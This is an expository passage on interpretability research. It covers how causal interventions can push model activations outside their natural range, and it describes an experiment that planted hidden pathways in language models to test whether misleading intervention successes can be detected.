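All these experiments put models into states that ordinary text might never produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a disc. If natural activity fills a disc of radius 1, a researcher can combine the first coordinate of the point (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1). The result, (1, 1), lies outside the disc, although each coordinate value occurs inside it. Grant and colleagues also found that three common intervention methods moved activity in real models away from what occurs naturally.

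A departure from the representations that ordinary inputs produce is harmless if the later layers ignore it. It is misleading if it activates a pathway that the model never uses on ordinary inputs and that pathway happens to give the expected answer. Heinzerling and Inui's pushes could have caused either kind of departure. The strongest pushes were as large as the extreme positions in the data, and the researchers added them to each item's existing position, so a person already near the late end of the line could end up far beyond it.

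In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how well researchers can detect when a successful intervention is misleading. They built hidden pathways into four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. These pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, so Liu and Chen could switch them off and see which successful interventions had depended on them. The tasks involved grammatical agreement and the choice between "he" and "she", not numbers.

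Distance from natural activity did not identify the misleading successes. In the pronoun task, successes that used a hidden pathway tended to be closer to natural activity than genuine ones. A better test restricted later units to the range they normally have when the model gives the same answer, then measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. This test worked well when the hidden pathway pushed individual units out of their range, but was much less reliable when only the combination of units was unusual.

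Methods that search for an effective direction were especially vulnerable to hidden pathways. In the pronoun task, when a hidden pathway visibly affected individual units, 81 to 100 per cent of one such method's successes depended mainly on that pathway. PLS is less vulnerable because it chooses its directions from natural activity, without optimising the effect of an intervention.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions relied on units outside their normal range. In one test on Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 per cent of successful interventions on grammatical agreement did, but Liu and Chen had barred the search in that test from the directions that carry the genuine signal.
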